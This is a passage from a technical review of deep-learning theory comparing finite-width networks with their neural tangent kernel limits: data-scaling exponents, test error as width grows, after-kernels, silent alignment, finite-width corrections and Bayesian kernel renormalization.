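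For dogs and horses, they used a small version of the Myrtle network. In their published code, it has four convolutional layers with $c$, $2c$, $4c$ and $8c$ channels and 3-by-3 filters, several rounds of average pooling, and a single output. They call $c$ the width. The network has just under 100,000 parameters at width 16, about 1.55 million at the standard width of 64, and almost 400 million at width 1,024. The SVHN network has four convolutional layers of equal width and no pooling. All the networks could fit their training data perfectly.

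In the main experiment, Vyas and colleagues measured each model's test error every time the number of training steps had grown by 10% and kept the lowest value. This form of early stopping uses the test images to choose the stopping time, which makes every error slightly too low, but it does so for all three models. They averaged the errors of the network and the empirical NTK over four random initialisations, except for the empirical NTK at the two largest dataset sizes, where repeating the run required too much computation. The infinite NTK has no random initialisation, so it needed only one run.

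### The exponents

To each learning curve, Vyas and colleagues fitted

$$L(n) = A\left(\frac1n + \alpha\right)^{\beta},$$

where $L(n)$ is the test error after training on $n$ images. They chose the three constants by least squares on the logarithms of the errors. While $1/n$ is much larger than $\alpha$, the formula is the familiar power law $A\,n^{-\beta}$. As $n$ grows, the error levels off at a floor of $A\alpha^\beta$, which allows for the fact that a network of a given size has some best accuracy that more data can't improve.

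If one ignores the floor, halving the error requires $n$ to grow by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$:

| Task | Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or horse | Network, width 64 | 0.307 | 9.6 times |
| Dog or horse | Infinite NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Dog or horse | Empirical NTK, width 64 | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Odd or even digit | Network, width 64 | 0.28 | 12 times |
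| Odd or even digit | Infinite NTK | 0.22 | 23 times |
| Odd or even digit | Empirical NTK, width 64 | 0.19 | 38 times |

The differences compound with each halving of the error. Cutting it from 16% to 4% would take about 90 times as much data for the dog-and-horse network, 670 times as much for the infinite NTK and 1,800 times as much for the empirical NTK.

On both tasks, the empirical NTK has a lower exponent than the infinite NTK, while the network has a higher one. Finite width thus made the linear model worse, as the variance argument predicts. The network has the same width and architecture as the empirical NTK, so its higher exponent must come from the part of training that the linear approximation at initialisation leaves out. According to Vyas and colleagues, earlier comparisons by Paccolat and colleagues and by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had already found that networks have better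 exponents than their empirical NTKs. Neither comparison included the infinite NTK, so neither could show whether the networks also had better exponents than their infinite-width limit.

With house numbers, the network had a lower error than the infinite NTK even on small datasets. With dogs and horses, it had no such advantage at small sizes, which fits the pattern of kernels doing well on small training sets. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the NTK's measure of similarity may be unsuited to parity, since a 3 and an 8 can look alike but need opposite labels.

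### How much weight the exponents can bear

Vyas and colleagues published the dog-and-horse network's errors at each dataset size, together with the errors of networks from which they had subtracted the initial output:

| Training images | Network | Network with initial output subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15.04% | 15.01% |
| 1,000 | 11.77% | 12.04% |
| 2,000 | 9.66% | 9.67% |
| 4,000 | 8.08% | 8.30% |
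| 8,000 | 6.58% | 6.68% |
| 16,000 | 5.45% | 5.46% |
| 32,000 | 4.96% | 4.59% |
| 64,000 | 4.12% | 4.15% |

They made this comparison because the three models share an exact limit only if the network's initial output is zero, and their networks didn't meet that condition. The two columns are almost the same, so the initial output makes little difference at this width. Numerical precision doesn't explain the network's advantage either. The kernels used 64-bit arithmetic and the networks 32-bit, but switching the network to 64-bit at 64,000 images lowered its error slightly, to 3.99%.

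The error falls more slowly as it nears its floor. Without a floor, an exponent of 0.307 implies that halving the error takes 9.6 times as much data. Halving it from 15.0% took about ten times as much, but going from 8.1% to 4.1% took sixteen times as much. A curve with this exponent that passes through the first and last values has a floor of roughly 3.3%, so according to the fit, this network could never get much below that error, however many images it trained on.

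The comparison with the kernels still holds despite this. As long as $\alpha$ isn't negative, a fitted curve is never steeper than its exponent. The infinite NTK therefore needs at least 26 times the data to halve its error, while the network needed only 16 times, even in the flatter part of its range. But from 16,000 to 64,000 images, the network's error fell by a factor of just 1.32, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.2, no better than the infinite NTK's exponent (though the kernel's own curve may also have flattened by then). This slope is weak evidence because it comes from few, somewhat noisy points, but it suggests that the gap between the exponents, 0.307 and 0.213, should not be extrapolated to millions of images at a fixed width of 64.

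The polynomial experiments of Atanasov and colleagues give a reason for the same caution. In those experiments, feature-learning networks eventually lost their lead over the infinite NTK because of variance over random initialisations. If something similar happens with images, a network of a given width will lose its advantage at some dataset size, and keeping it would require widening the network or averaging the predictions of several. Vyas and colleagues averaged their networks' errors, not their predictions, so their results don't show how much of the flattening is due to variance.

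### Other widths and other optimiser settings

The exponent of 0.307 belongs to one width and one set of training choices. Vyas and colleagues changed these one or two at a time on the dog-and-horse task. Against an infinite NTK at 0.213, the network's exponents were as follows:

| Change to the main experiment | Network's exponent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| Width 16 | 0.276 |
| Width 1,024 | 0.279 |
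| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| All training images in every step | 0.294 |
| No momentum, learning rate 10 | 0.310 |
| No early stopping, width 512 | 0.292 |

Without early stopping, the infinite NTK's exponent was 0.219, so the network was still ahead. The full-batch result matters because many researchers suspected that the noise of small random batches helps networks generalise. The network lost little of its advantage when trained without that noise.

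Vyas and colleagues report no uncertainty for the exponents, and each is based on a handful of dataset sizes. The differences between 0.276, 0.279 and 0.307 are too small to support much of a conclusion, since a modest change in the learning rate has about as large an effect. Still, all eight exponents lie well above those of both kernels. Taken at face value, the numbers show that making the network sixteen times wider, from 64 to 1,024, moved its exponent less than a third of the way towards the infinite NTK's.

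### Test error as the network widens

For the effect of width itself, Vyas and colleagues fixed the number of training examples and varied only the width. They did this in three settings:

- the Myrtle network on 4,000 images of dogs and horses, with widths from 16 to 1,024;
- the unpooled network on 1,000 house-number images, with widths up to 4,096;
- a fully connected network with three hidden layers on an artificial task.

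In the artificial task, each input starts as a list $z$ of 30 random signs, $+1$ or $-1$. The network receives $x = z+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 0.25 in every position, and must predict $y = z_1z_2$, so the other 28 numbers are irrelevant. The best possible rule multiplies the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Noise flips each of these signs about 2.3% of the time, so even this rule gets about 4.4% of the labels wrong.

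In each case, the empirical NTK's error fell steadily with width towards the infinite NTK's error. The network's error also fell at first, but beyond some width it rose towards the infinite NTK's error from below. This rise was stronger on house numbers than on dogs and horses. On house numbers and the artificial task, Vyas and colleagues trained every network to convergence and averaged over eight initialisations, so the stopping rule cannot have produced the rise in those two settings.

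The empirical NTK improves steadily with width because extra width reduces the randomness of the initial kernel. The network should benefit in the same way. If its error rises anyway, it must be losing the ability to move away from its initial kernel, which the empirical NTK never had. In Bahri and colleagues' formula $L_\infty + c/w$, $c$ is positive for the linearised network and, if the formula already applies at these widths, negative for the original network.

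The rise is also distinct from the double-descent peak, because these networks were already past the interpolation threshold. Vyas and colleagues describe it as a further ascent after the second descent. Lee and colleagues had already found a best width for an unpooled convolutional network, but their pooled networks kept improving with width across the range they tried on the full CIFAR-10. The Myrtle network also has pooling, and with only 4,000 images its decline in performance became visible at widths a computer could handle.

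The size of the training set probably explains why such declines are hard to find. Vyas and colleagues point out that a network is equivalent to its NTK when its width is much larger than the number of training examples, but almost every network in practice has far more examples than neurons per layer. The house-number experiment was unusual in having more channels (4,096) than images (1,000). Its decline was also clearer than in the dog-and-horse experiment, which had at most 1,024 channels in the first layer and 4,000 images. Vyas and colleagues leave open how to explain the behaviour of overparameterised networks whose width is much smaller than their training set.

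### What they observed and what follows from the theorem

Vyas and colleagues observed test error rising over the widths they could train. They inferred from the convergence theorem that the error continues to rise until it reaches that of the infinite-width NTK. They also relied on the theorem to conclude that widening the network must eventually increase test error on larger training sets, where they measured learning curves at only a few widths. They acknowledge that the necessary widths may be too large to test.

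If a network of width 1,024 has a lower test error than the infinite NTK at some number of examples $n$, then test error at that $n$ must rise at some larger width, unless the theorem does not apply to this training procedure.

The networks did not start with zero output. In the limit, however, what remains of their initial function would only add variance, which would make the eventual rise larger, if anything.

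A more serious objection is that Vyas and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width, so tuning each width separately could remove some of the rise they observed. But tuning cannot remove all of it if the rate stays below the critical value. In the infinite-width limit, such a rate affects the final predictions only through the choice of when to stop. A network that beats the well-tuned infinite NTK at some finite width must therefore lose that advantage as width grows, whichever rates below the critical value are used. Under these conditions, premise 2, that the benefit of width never reverses, is false.

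The theorem is less informative about the exponents because it applies to one dataset size at a time, and the width it requires grows with $n$. A wide enough network will have the same learning curve as the infinite NTK over any fixed range of dataset sizes, but there may be no single width at which the two curves agree for every $n$.

### Very small learning rates

Cutting the learning rate tenfold lowered the network's exponent only to 0.262. Cutting it a thousandfold, to 0.004, lowered the exponent to 0.204, between the empirical NTK's 0.185 and the infinite NTK's 0.213. At 4,000 images, networks trained with very low learning rates had a higher error than the infinite NTK but a lower error than the empirical NTK.

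On dogs and horses, a network with 64 channels beat the NTK limit only when it trained at a practical learning rate. Finite width was also necessary, because below the critical value the learning rate makes almost no difference to an infinitely wide network.

Vyas and colleagues leave open whether any of the difference between the exponents of finite networks and those of their empirical NTKs would remain under gradient flow. Answering this would have required repeating the slow training at many widths, which was computationally infeasible. Even with 4,000 images and one width, they could not tell whether their lowest learning rate was low enough for the error to have settled at its gradient-flow value.

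Training on the artificial task took little enough compute that Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran could lower the learning rate until the network's test error stopped changing, a sign that they had reached gradient flow. The network still had a lower error than both of its kernels at that point, and higher learning rates lowered its error further. So a finite network can sometimes beat its NTK limit without a large learning rate. But the label in this task is a product of two inputs, and Mori and Ueda found that the NTK fails almost completely on such labels, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

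It remains unclear why slow training hurt the dog-and-horse network so much. The drop to 0.204 does not follow from an earlier result in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (2020), where the NTK limit became the best available approximation to a network with one hidden layer when the learning rate fell from 0.02 to 0.0002. The terms that the NTK limit ignores depend on products of weight changes, so they shrink with the square of the learning rate. But that experiment fixed training at 50 passes through the data, so the weights also changed much less in total at the lower rate. A network that takes smaller steps until it fits the data can still end up far from its initial weights.

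### How far the result reaches

Vyas and colleagues formally claim only that there exist a natural task and an architecture for which the network has a better exponent than its NTKs over a wide range of practical widths and learning rates. One such example is enough to refute the idea that the NTK limit is always best, but it doesn't show how common such examples are.

Both image tasks have two classes, and the dog-and-horse images are synthetic. The study uses squared loss throughout, while most classifiers train with cross-entropy. The width curves come from 4,000 and 1,000 images, far fewer than people normally use. For larger datasets, the only evidence about width is learning curves at a few widths.

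The study's most important restriction for the wider question is its use of the NTK parameterisation. Vyas and colleagues chose it to study the feature learning that occurs only because width is finite. Their width curves are therefore not evidence against infinite width under the maximal update parameterisation (muP), in which the hidden layers learn features at any width.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion using all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan describe it in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (2024), a blog post that draws on work co-authored by Vyas. They started with a 64-channel convolutional network and widened it under two parameterisations. Test loss rose with width under the NTK parameterisation, with all other settings fixed, but fell under muP. They call the decline in performance under NTK "entirely an artifact of the parameterization".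 However, they trained for only a few passes through the data, so slower learning may partly explain the wider NTK networks' higher loss, and the experiment does not establish which network would do better after fitting the training data perfectly.

### The journal version and later evidence

The study appeared in a journal the following year under a new title, *Empirical Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2023). The abstract states the same findings in the same words, but its final sentence now refers to limits to understanding "scaling laws" instead of "generalization". The new wording fits the evidence better because the experiments test how error changes with data, width and training time, and a theory could get these changes wrong and still explain other aspects of generalisation.

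Later work supports the claim about exponents in a somewhat different setting. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, trained residual convolutional networks on CIFAR-5m in a single pass, so that every step used new images. They tracked the test loss against the number of training steps. In their simplified model, if the loss of a network in the kernel regime falls as $t^{-b}$ after $t$ steps, with $b$ less than 1, then feature learning changes the exponent to

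$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

For CIFAR-5m they estimated $b = 0.075$, which gives an improved exponent of about 0.14, nearly twice as large. The real networks followed this prediction at first and later improved even faster. Because each image appears only once, the number of steps also measures the amount of data, so the result is loosely comparable to that of Vyas and colleagues. It is not a replication, because the networks did not train to a perfect fit on a fixed set of images and the exponent describes the loss instead of the error rate.

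The evidence on width is more mixed. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks on small datasets with Adam and cross-entropy, and looked for the width at which feature learning starts to fade. One of their measures was the relative growth of the empirical NTK's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) from initialization to the point of lowest test loss. In the wider networks, this growth fell with width $w$ roughly as $w^{-0.8}$ for the shallower architecture and $w^{-0.7}$ for the deeper one, so a tenfold increase in width made it five to six times smaller. They estimate that the transition starts at about 500 neurons per layer for two sets of simple greyscale images and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

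These widths are similar to those at which Vyas and colleagues saw networks get worse on small training sets, so the move towards the kernel regime may not be limited to the squared loss or plain gradient descent. Yet Nikolaou and colleagues report that test performance improves with width, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.5. A network can evidently lose some of its feature learning without an immediate rise in test error, perhaps because the benefit of lower variance is greater at that point. Nikolaou and colleagues also trained their networks on little data, and they warn that the results may not hold when the amount of data is better matched to the size of the network.

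## How training changes the kernel of a finite network

On the dogs-and-horses task, the 64-channel network had a better data-scaling exponent than its linear approximation at initialisation, although both had the same architecture, width and optimiser. The linear approximation keeps its initial gradients, while the network's gradients change as its weights move. Researchers can track this change by computing the empirical NTK from the network's current weights at any point in training. The empirical NTK at the end of training is called the after-kernel, and researchers can use it to test directly where the network's advantage comes from.

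### Refitting the data with the trained network's kernel

The test is to train a network on $n$ examples, compute its after-kernel, and run kernel regression with that kernel on $n$ labelled examples. The regression formula is the same as for the initial kernel, and only the similarities differ. If this regression has about the same test error as the network, the changed similarities are enough to explain why the network has lower test error than regression with its initial kernel.

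A linear approximation around the trained weights normally includes the trained network's own output, so it would match the network before fitting any labels. Vyas and colleagues therefore left out that output and kept only the part that depends on the gradients, so the refit started from zero. On dogs and horses, the refit's learning curve lay very close to the network's, and it also lay close when they refitted on $n$ images that the network had never trained on. A kernel might look better matched to the labels on the network's own training images than it really is, because training moved the weights to fit those labels. The agreement between the two refits suggests that this effect is small.

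*Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) introduced the term "after-kernel". Instead of regression, Long used a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates the two classes of training examples with the widest possible margin. The tasks were to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, handwritten 5s from 6s, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The two networks, one convolutional and one fully connected with four hidden layers of 94 neurons, each had about 100,000 parameters. The after-kernel had a much lower test error than the initial kernel for the fully connected network on digits and for the convolutional network on cats and dogs. For the convolutional network on digits, the initial kernel was already good, so there was less to gain.

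Long also computed the kernel at several points during training. For much of that time, a support vector machine using the current kernel had a much lower test error than the network itself, and the network caught up only later. The kernel therefore captured useful similarities before the network's predictions fully reflected them. On 3s and 8s, the support vector machine was still ahead when the network's training error was almost zero, so the match between a network and its after-kernel is not exact.

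In the same study, networks trained at larger learning rates ended up with better kernels, even though Long stopped all of them at the same training loss. This may help explain why the dog-and-horse network lost most of its advantage when Vyas and colleagues cut its learning rate a thousandfold.

In *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020) likewise found that the kernel at the end of training outperforms the initial one, for a network with one hidden layer on an artificial task and for a 16-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits. According to the review *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020), such a kernel performs essentially as well as the network itself.

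Part of this agreement has an algebraic cause. In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^D$, where $D$ is the number of layers of weights. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

$$\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta) = D\,f(x;\theta).$$

The trained network is thus a linear function of its own gradients, with coefficients $\theta/D$, so a refit with the after-kernel can always represent it. But kernel regression picks the smallest coefficients that fit the labels, and these may differ from $\theta/D$. In the experiments, the smallest coefficients give about the same test error as $\theta/D$.

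Computing the after-kernel requires training the network first, so the kernel can't replace training as a way to get good predictions. It also doesn't explain how gradient descent learns a good measure of similarity between inputs.

### When the final kernel accounts for all of training

A network has a different kernel at every step, and in principle its final function depends on all of them. Under gradient flow, the equation for the outputs gives

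$$f(x,\infty) = f(x,0) + \int_0^\infty k_t(x)\cdot\big(y-u(t)\big)\,dt,$$

where $k_t(x)$ is the vector of similarities between $x$ and the training inputs at time $t$. If most of the error disappears before the kernel reaches its final form, the earlier kernels have done most of the work. There is then no general reason for the final kernel to reproduce the result.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, identified a condition under which it does. Suppose the kernel takes on its final shape while it is still very small, and afterwards only grows. While it is small, the outputs hardly move. From then on $K_t = g(t)K_\infty$, where $g(t)$ is a growing number, and the errors obey

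$$\frac{d(y-u)}{dt} = -g(t)\,K_\infty\,(y-u).$$

The factor $g(t)$ changes only the speed of training. In rescaled time $\tau$, where $d\tau = g(t)\,dt$, the network trains as if its kernel were the constant $K_\infty$, so it ends at the kernel regression solution for its after-kernel. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment because the kernel adapts to the task while the loss barely changes.

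They worked out the details for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, $f(x)=a^\top W x$, whose kernel is

$$k(x,x') = x^\top W^\top W x' + |a|^2\,x\cdot x'.$$

Let the label be $s\,\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ is a unit vector and $s$ sets the size of the labels. With small initial weights, $W$ soon develops one dominant direction, $\beta$, and the kernel gains a term proportional to $(\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x')$. Two inputs are then more similar under the kernel if their components along $\beta$, the direction that determines the label, have the same sign. This change in the kernel takes a time of order $1/s$. The loss begins to fall only after a time of order $\log(s/\sigma^2)/s$, where $\sigma^2$ sets the initial weight variance, so smaller initial weights lengthen the gap between the change in the kernel and the fall in the loss.

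Atanasov and colleagues found the same pattern in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The kernel's alignment with the labels settled at about time 50, while the loss and the kernel's overall size began to change at about time 300. Regression predicted the trained network's outputs well with the after-kernel but not with the initial kernel.

They had whitened these images, as the theory requires. When the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, the kernel must keep changing shape while the loss falls, and the trained network no longer matches regression with its after-kernel. The theory also requires small initial weights, whereas Vyas and colleagues started from weights of the usual size. The theory therefore doesn't fully explain why their refits matched so well.

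### Changes that help and changes that hurt

Paccolat and colleagues use an artificial task to show how the kernel can change usefully. The inputs are random points in $d$ dimensions, but the label depends on only one coordinate, so the labels form stripes across the input space. The initial NTK treats all directions alike, so it may treat two points in the same stripe as very different because they are far apart along the stripe. In networks that learn features, the incoming weights grow much more along the informative direction than along the others, up to a ratio of order $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training points. This has the effect of compressing the data along the irrelevant directions. After this change, the kernel's leading eigenvectors, which are the easiest for it to learn, carry much more information about the labels.

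Long looked for a comparable change in image networks by swapping the top left and bottom right quarters of each test image. This preserves most local details, such as the texture of fur, but scrambles the layout. The swap altered the trained convolutional networks' gradients much more than it altered their gradients before training, so training had made their kernels more sensitive to layout. The effect was large for images of cats and dogs.

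Training can also change the kernel for the worse. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) created classification tasks from CIFAR-10 images, labelling the images in each task by the sign of one eigenfunction of the initial NTK. The same tasks tended to be harder for both the networks and their linear approximations, but the linear approximations were much more accurate on new images. The researchers found that the networks overfitted mainly because their kernels changed. During training, the kernel rotated mostly along a single axis, which helped the network fit its training labels quickly but sometimes made its predictions on new images worse.

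These labels were constructed to suit the initial kernel, but such a fit doesn't always put networks at a disadvantage. In another set of tasks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made the label depend on one linear direction in the input. They constructed these directions to align well with the linear approximations, yet the networks did much better than the approximations. A good match between the labels and the initial kernel therefore doesn't determine whether a change in the kernel will help or hurt.

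### How much data the kernel must see

The refits by Vyas and colleagues that matched the network used kernels from networks trained on as many images as the refits themselves. Perhaps 10,000 images are enough to learn good similarities for dogs and horses, and further images only help to fit a better function with the same kernel. If so, kernel theory would describe learning on all larger datasets, with a learned kernel in place of the NTK.

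To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained networks on $m$ images and refitted each after-kernel $K_m$ on a different number of images, $n$. They first held $n$ at 500 and increased $m$ from 500 to 1,024,000. The test error kept falling. Since the regression always had 500 labels to work with, the improvement must have come from the kernel, and it had not stopped at a million images. (They took each after-kernel from the point in training where the network's test error was lowest.)

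They then froze the kernel and varied $n$. The kernel from a network trained on 16,000 images had an exponent of 0.103, and the kernel from a larger training set (64,000 images according to the study's text, 32,000 according to the plot's caption) had an exponent of 0.097. Both are far below the network's 0.307 and also below the 0.185 of the empirical NTK at initialisation.

It may seem odd that a kernel should get a worse exponent by learning about the task. But the exponent measures only how fast the error falls as the refit receives more labels. An after-kernel already contains much of what its network learned from $m$ labels, so it has a low error with only a few hundred labels and gains less from each additional one. Suppose an after-kernel has 7% error at 500 examples and an exponent of 0.1, while a network has 15% error and an exponent of 0.3:

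| Examples | After-kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| 22,600 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 64,000 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3% | 1.5% |

The kernel is ahead up to about 22,600 examples and falls further and further behind after that.

The real curves must meet in roughly this way, and should do so near $n=m$, where the refit and the network use the same amount of data and have nearly the same error. At smaller $n$, the after-kernel benefits from labels that a network trained on $n$ images lacks, so its curve starts lower than the network's. Since the two curves meet near $m$, the after-kernel's curve has to be flatter in between.

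The low exponents are thus partly due to the experiment's design. They show that the kernel was still improving somewhere below $m$ images, but a flat curve below $m$ can't show that the kernel keeps improving beyond $m$. The refits on 500 images are better evidence for that, and so is the lower error of the kernel from the larger training set compared with the one from 16,000 images.

These results also bear on theories of how error falls with more data. Existing theories, including that of Bahri and colleagues, assume a fixed representation of the inputs. Vyas and colleagues argue that a fuller theory needs a representation that improves as the dataset grows.

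### Rapid change or steady improvement

Researchers disagree about when during training the kernel changes. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) reported that it changes rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then slowly over a long phase. Long also found that most of the improvement came within a few epochs for fully connected networks on digits. Vyas and colleagues deny that there is such a transition.

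Fort and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They compared kernel matrices $K$ and $K'$ from two moments in training by the distance

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K K'^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(K K^{\top})}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(K' K'^{\top})}},$$

which is zero if the kernel has changed only in overall size. Dividing the distance between kernels 0.4 epochs apart by that time gives a velocity. It dropped steeply in the first epochs and then settled at a low, constant value above zero. The same pattern appeared at a constant learning rate, so scheduled cuts in the rate had not caused the slowdown.

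To measure how useful the kernel was, they also trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation around the weights it had reached, and continued training that approximation. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linear training from the start. But to match a network trained normally for 200 epochs, they had to wait until epoch 30 to 90 to switch.

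Another experiment switched from the same point in training to either this linear training or ordinary training at a very low learning rate. Ordinary training had a lower error if the switch came in the first few epochs, but the difference disappeared for later switches. The early change in a finite network's gradients therefore helped even when the network trained slowly.

Vyas and colleagues trained their dog-and-horse network on 64,000 images for 32 epochs, by which time its training error was below 5%. At many points during training, they took the current kernel, refitted it from zero on the whole training set and recorded the test error. For the first 140 steps, a little under half an epoch, the kernel hardly improved, and the network performed about as well as its initial linear approximation. From then on, the logarithm of the refit's test error fell in a nearly straight line against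 the logarithm of training time, with no later slowdown. The house-number network behaved similarly.

A straight line on logarithmic axes can look like two phases on ordinary ones. Suppose the error of the refitted kernel is 12% after one epoch and falls as one over the square root of training time, reaching 6% after 4 epochs, 3% after 16 and 1.5% after 64. The error drops by six percentage points between epochs 1 and 4, but by only one and a half between epochs 16 and 64. On ordinary axes, this would look like a sudden improvement followed by a slow one, although the same rule holds throughout. Vyas and colleagues therefore regard their results as compatible with the earlier measurements and dispute only the interpretation.

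The choice of axes doesn't fully explain the differences between the studies, because they also measured different things. The velocity that Fort and colleagues measured includes every change in the kernel's shape, even changes that don't affect test error. They also started linear training from the partly trained network's predictions, while Vyas and colleagues started their refits from zero. Fort and colleagues also found another kind of transition, which a plot of test error against time can't confirm or rule out, whatever its axes. They copied a partly trained network and trained the two copies on different random batches. Copies made after the first two or three epochs ended up in the same region of low error, with no barrier on the straight line between their weights, while copies made earlier ended up in different regions.

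The studies agree that a kernel from the first few epochs can't replace the rest of training. Fort and colleagues had to train for 15% to 45% of the full training time to obtain a kernel as good as the network. Vyas and colleagues measured learning curves for kernels frozen after 10 and 32 epochs, and the network's curve had a better exponent than either kernel's.

*Spectral Reach* measures which eigenvalues of the empirical NTK are driving the fall in loss at a given moment. Learning moves from the largest eigenvalues to smaller ones throughout training, and larger models reach smaller eigenvalues. A fixed kernel also learns the directions with large eigenvalues first, so this pattern does not necessarily mean that the kernel is changing.

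### Corrections in powers of one over the width

The NTK limit is the leading term of a series in $1/w$, where $w$ is the width. One might hope that adding the next term or two would describe how the kernel of a real network changes. By the chain rule, the kernel evolves under gradient flow as

$$\frac{d}{dt}k_t(x,x') = -\sum_{j=1}^n (u_j-y_j)\;\nabla_\theta k_t(x,x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta).$$

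The gradient of the kernel contains second derivatives of the network's output. These also change during training, at a rate that involves third derivatives, and so on. To get a solvable theory, theorists have to treat some higher derivative as constant, because its changes are small in wide networks.

The calculations are long even before training begins. For a network with one hidden layer, the initial kernel is an average over independent neurons, so its expected value equals the infinite NTK at every width. In deeper networks, the second hidden layer receives signals that depend on the first layer's random weights. The average of a nonlinear function of a random quantity generally differs from the function of its average, and the expected kernel becomes

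$$\mathbb{E}\big[k_w(x,x')\big] = \Theta(x,x') + \frac{\Theta^{\{1\}}(x,x')}{w} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{w^2}\right).$$

In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) simplified the calculations with Feynman diagrams, a tool from particle physics in which each drawing represents one term of an expansion around a normal distribution. They calculated the first finite-width correction for fully connected networks with GeLU neurons, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The result agreed with averages over 100,000 randomly initialised networks at widths down to about 20. They also proved that with ReLU neurons, the expected similarity of an input to itself has no finite-width correction at any order.

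This accuracy is remarkable for such narrow networks, but it concerns the statistics of the kernel before training. Predicting the kernel's first changes during training also requires statistics of the higher derivatives, which the diagrams give rules for calculating. Even then, the truncated series may not describe a long training run well. The sum in the equation for $dk_t/dt$ has one term per training example, so a correction that looks negligible for a hundred examples may be large for 50,000. According to Vyas and colleagues, the existing expansions need widths much greater than people use in practice, particularly with training sets of practical size.

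Vyas and colleagues tested a model that allows the kernel to change but keeps the second derivatives at their initial values. It replaces the network by

$$f(x;\theta_0) + g(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top H(x)\,(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $g(x)$ holds the first derivatives of the output at initialisation and $H(x)$ the second. In this model the parameter gradient is $g(x)+H(x)(\theta-\theta_0)$, so the kernel can adapt to the labels as the weights move. They trained the model on dogs and horses with the settings of their main experiment, and it did not recover the network's exponent.

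In a companion experiment, they took the second derivatives from a trained network instead, discarded the output and the first derivatives, and fitted what was left to the same images. This purely quadratic model performed almost as well as the network. Training had therefore changed the second derivatives in a useful way too, and a theory that holds them fixed leaves this out. (For ReLU networks without added constants, the scaling argument for the after-kernel applies here as well: $\theta^\top H(x)\,\theta$ is proportional to the network's output, so the quadratic model can represent the trained network.)

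The failure of the second-order model doesn't refute the $1/w$ series where the width is large compared with the training set. The network in this test had only 64 channels in its first layer and was trained on up to tens of thousands of images, so there was little reason to expect the series to be accurate after two terms.

### Bayesian networks whose width grows with the data

Another approach is to let the width $w$ and the number of examples $n$ go to infinity together at a fixed ratio, so that finite-width effects remain in the limit. Most results on this proportional regime concern Bayesian networks, whose ordinary infinite-width limit is regression with the NNGP kernel. Aitchison proposed in 2019 that finite-width effects give deep networks their advantage over kernel methods, and the proportional regime makes it possible to calculate them.

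Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to nonlinear networks with several hidden layers. In a finite network, the similarities between the signals in each layer vary randomly around their infinite-width values. Baglioni and colleagues assume that these variations follow the same law as in a network without nonlinearities, where the law is known exactly. For a fully connected network with one output, this reduces the effect of finite width to one random number $q_\ell$ per hidden layer. Given these numbers, the outputs on the training inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance

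$$q_1 q_2\cdots q_L\,\Sigma,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of the NNGP kernel. Before training, each $q_\ell$ has the distribution of an average of $w$ squared standard normal numbers. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/w}$, or 0.1 at a width of 200.

Such small variations matter because the labels can select among them. Take one hidden layer and labels that the network must fit exactly. A value of $q$ far from 1 is improbable in a wide network, with a negative log-probability that grows as $\tfrac w2(q-1-\ln q)$. The labels have their own preference, since under a normal distribution with covariance $q\,\Sigma$ their negative log-probability is $\tfrac12\big(n\ln q + y^\top\Sigma^{-1}y/q\big)$ plus a constant. Minimising the sum gives

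$$q^2 + (\rho-1)\,q - \rho s = 0, \qquad \rho = \frac nw, \quad s = \frac{y^\top\Sigma^{-1}y}{n}.$$

$s$ measures how large the labels are relative to the size expected under the kernel. If $s=4$ and there are 100 neurons per example, $q$ is 1.03 and the NNGP limit is nearly right. At the same $s$ with one neuron per example, $q$ is 2 and the kernel doubles.

But doubling a kernel does not change which inputs count as similar. If $k$ is the vector of similarities between a new input and the training inputs, the average prediction with the rescaled kernel is

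$$(q\,k)^\top (q\,\Sigma)^{-1}y = k^\top\Sigma^{-1}y,$$

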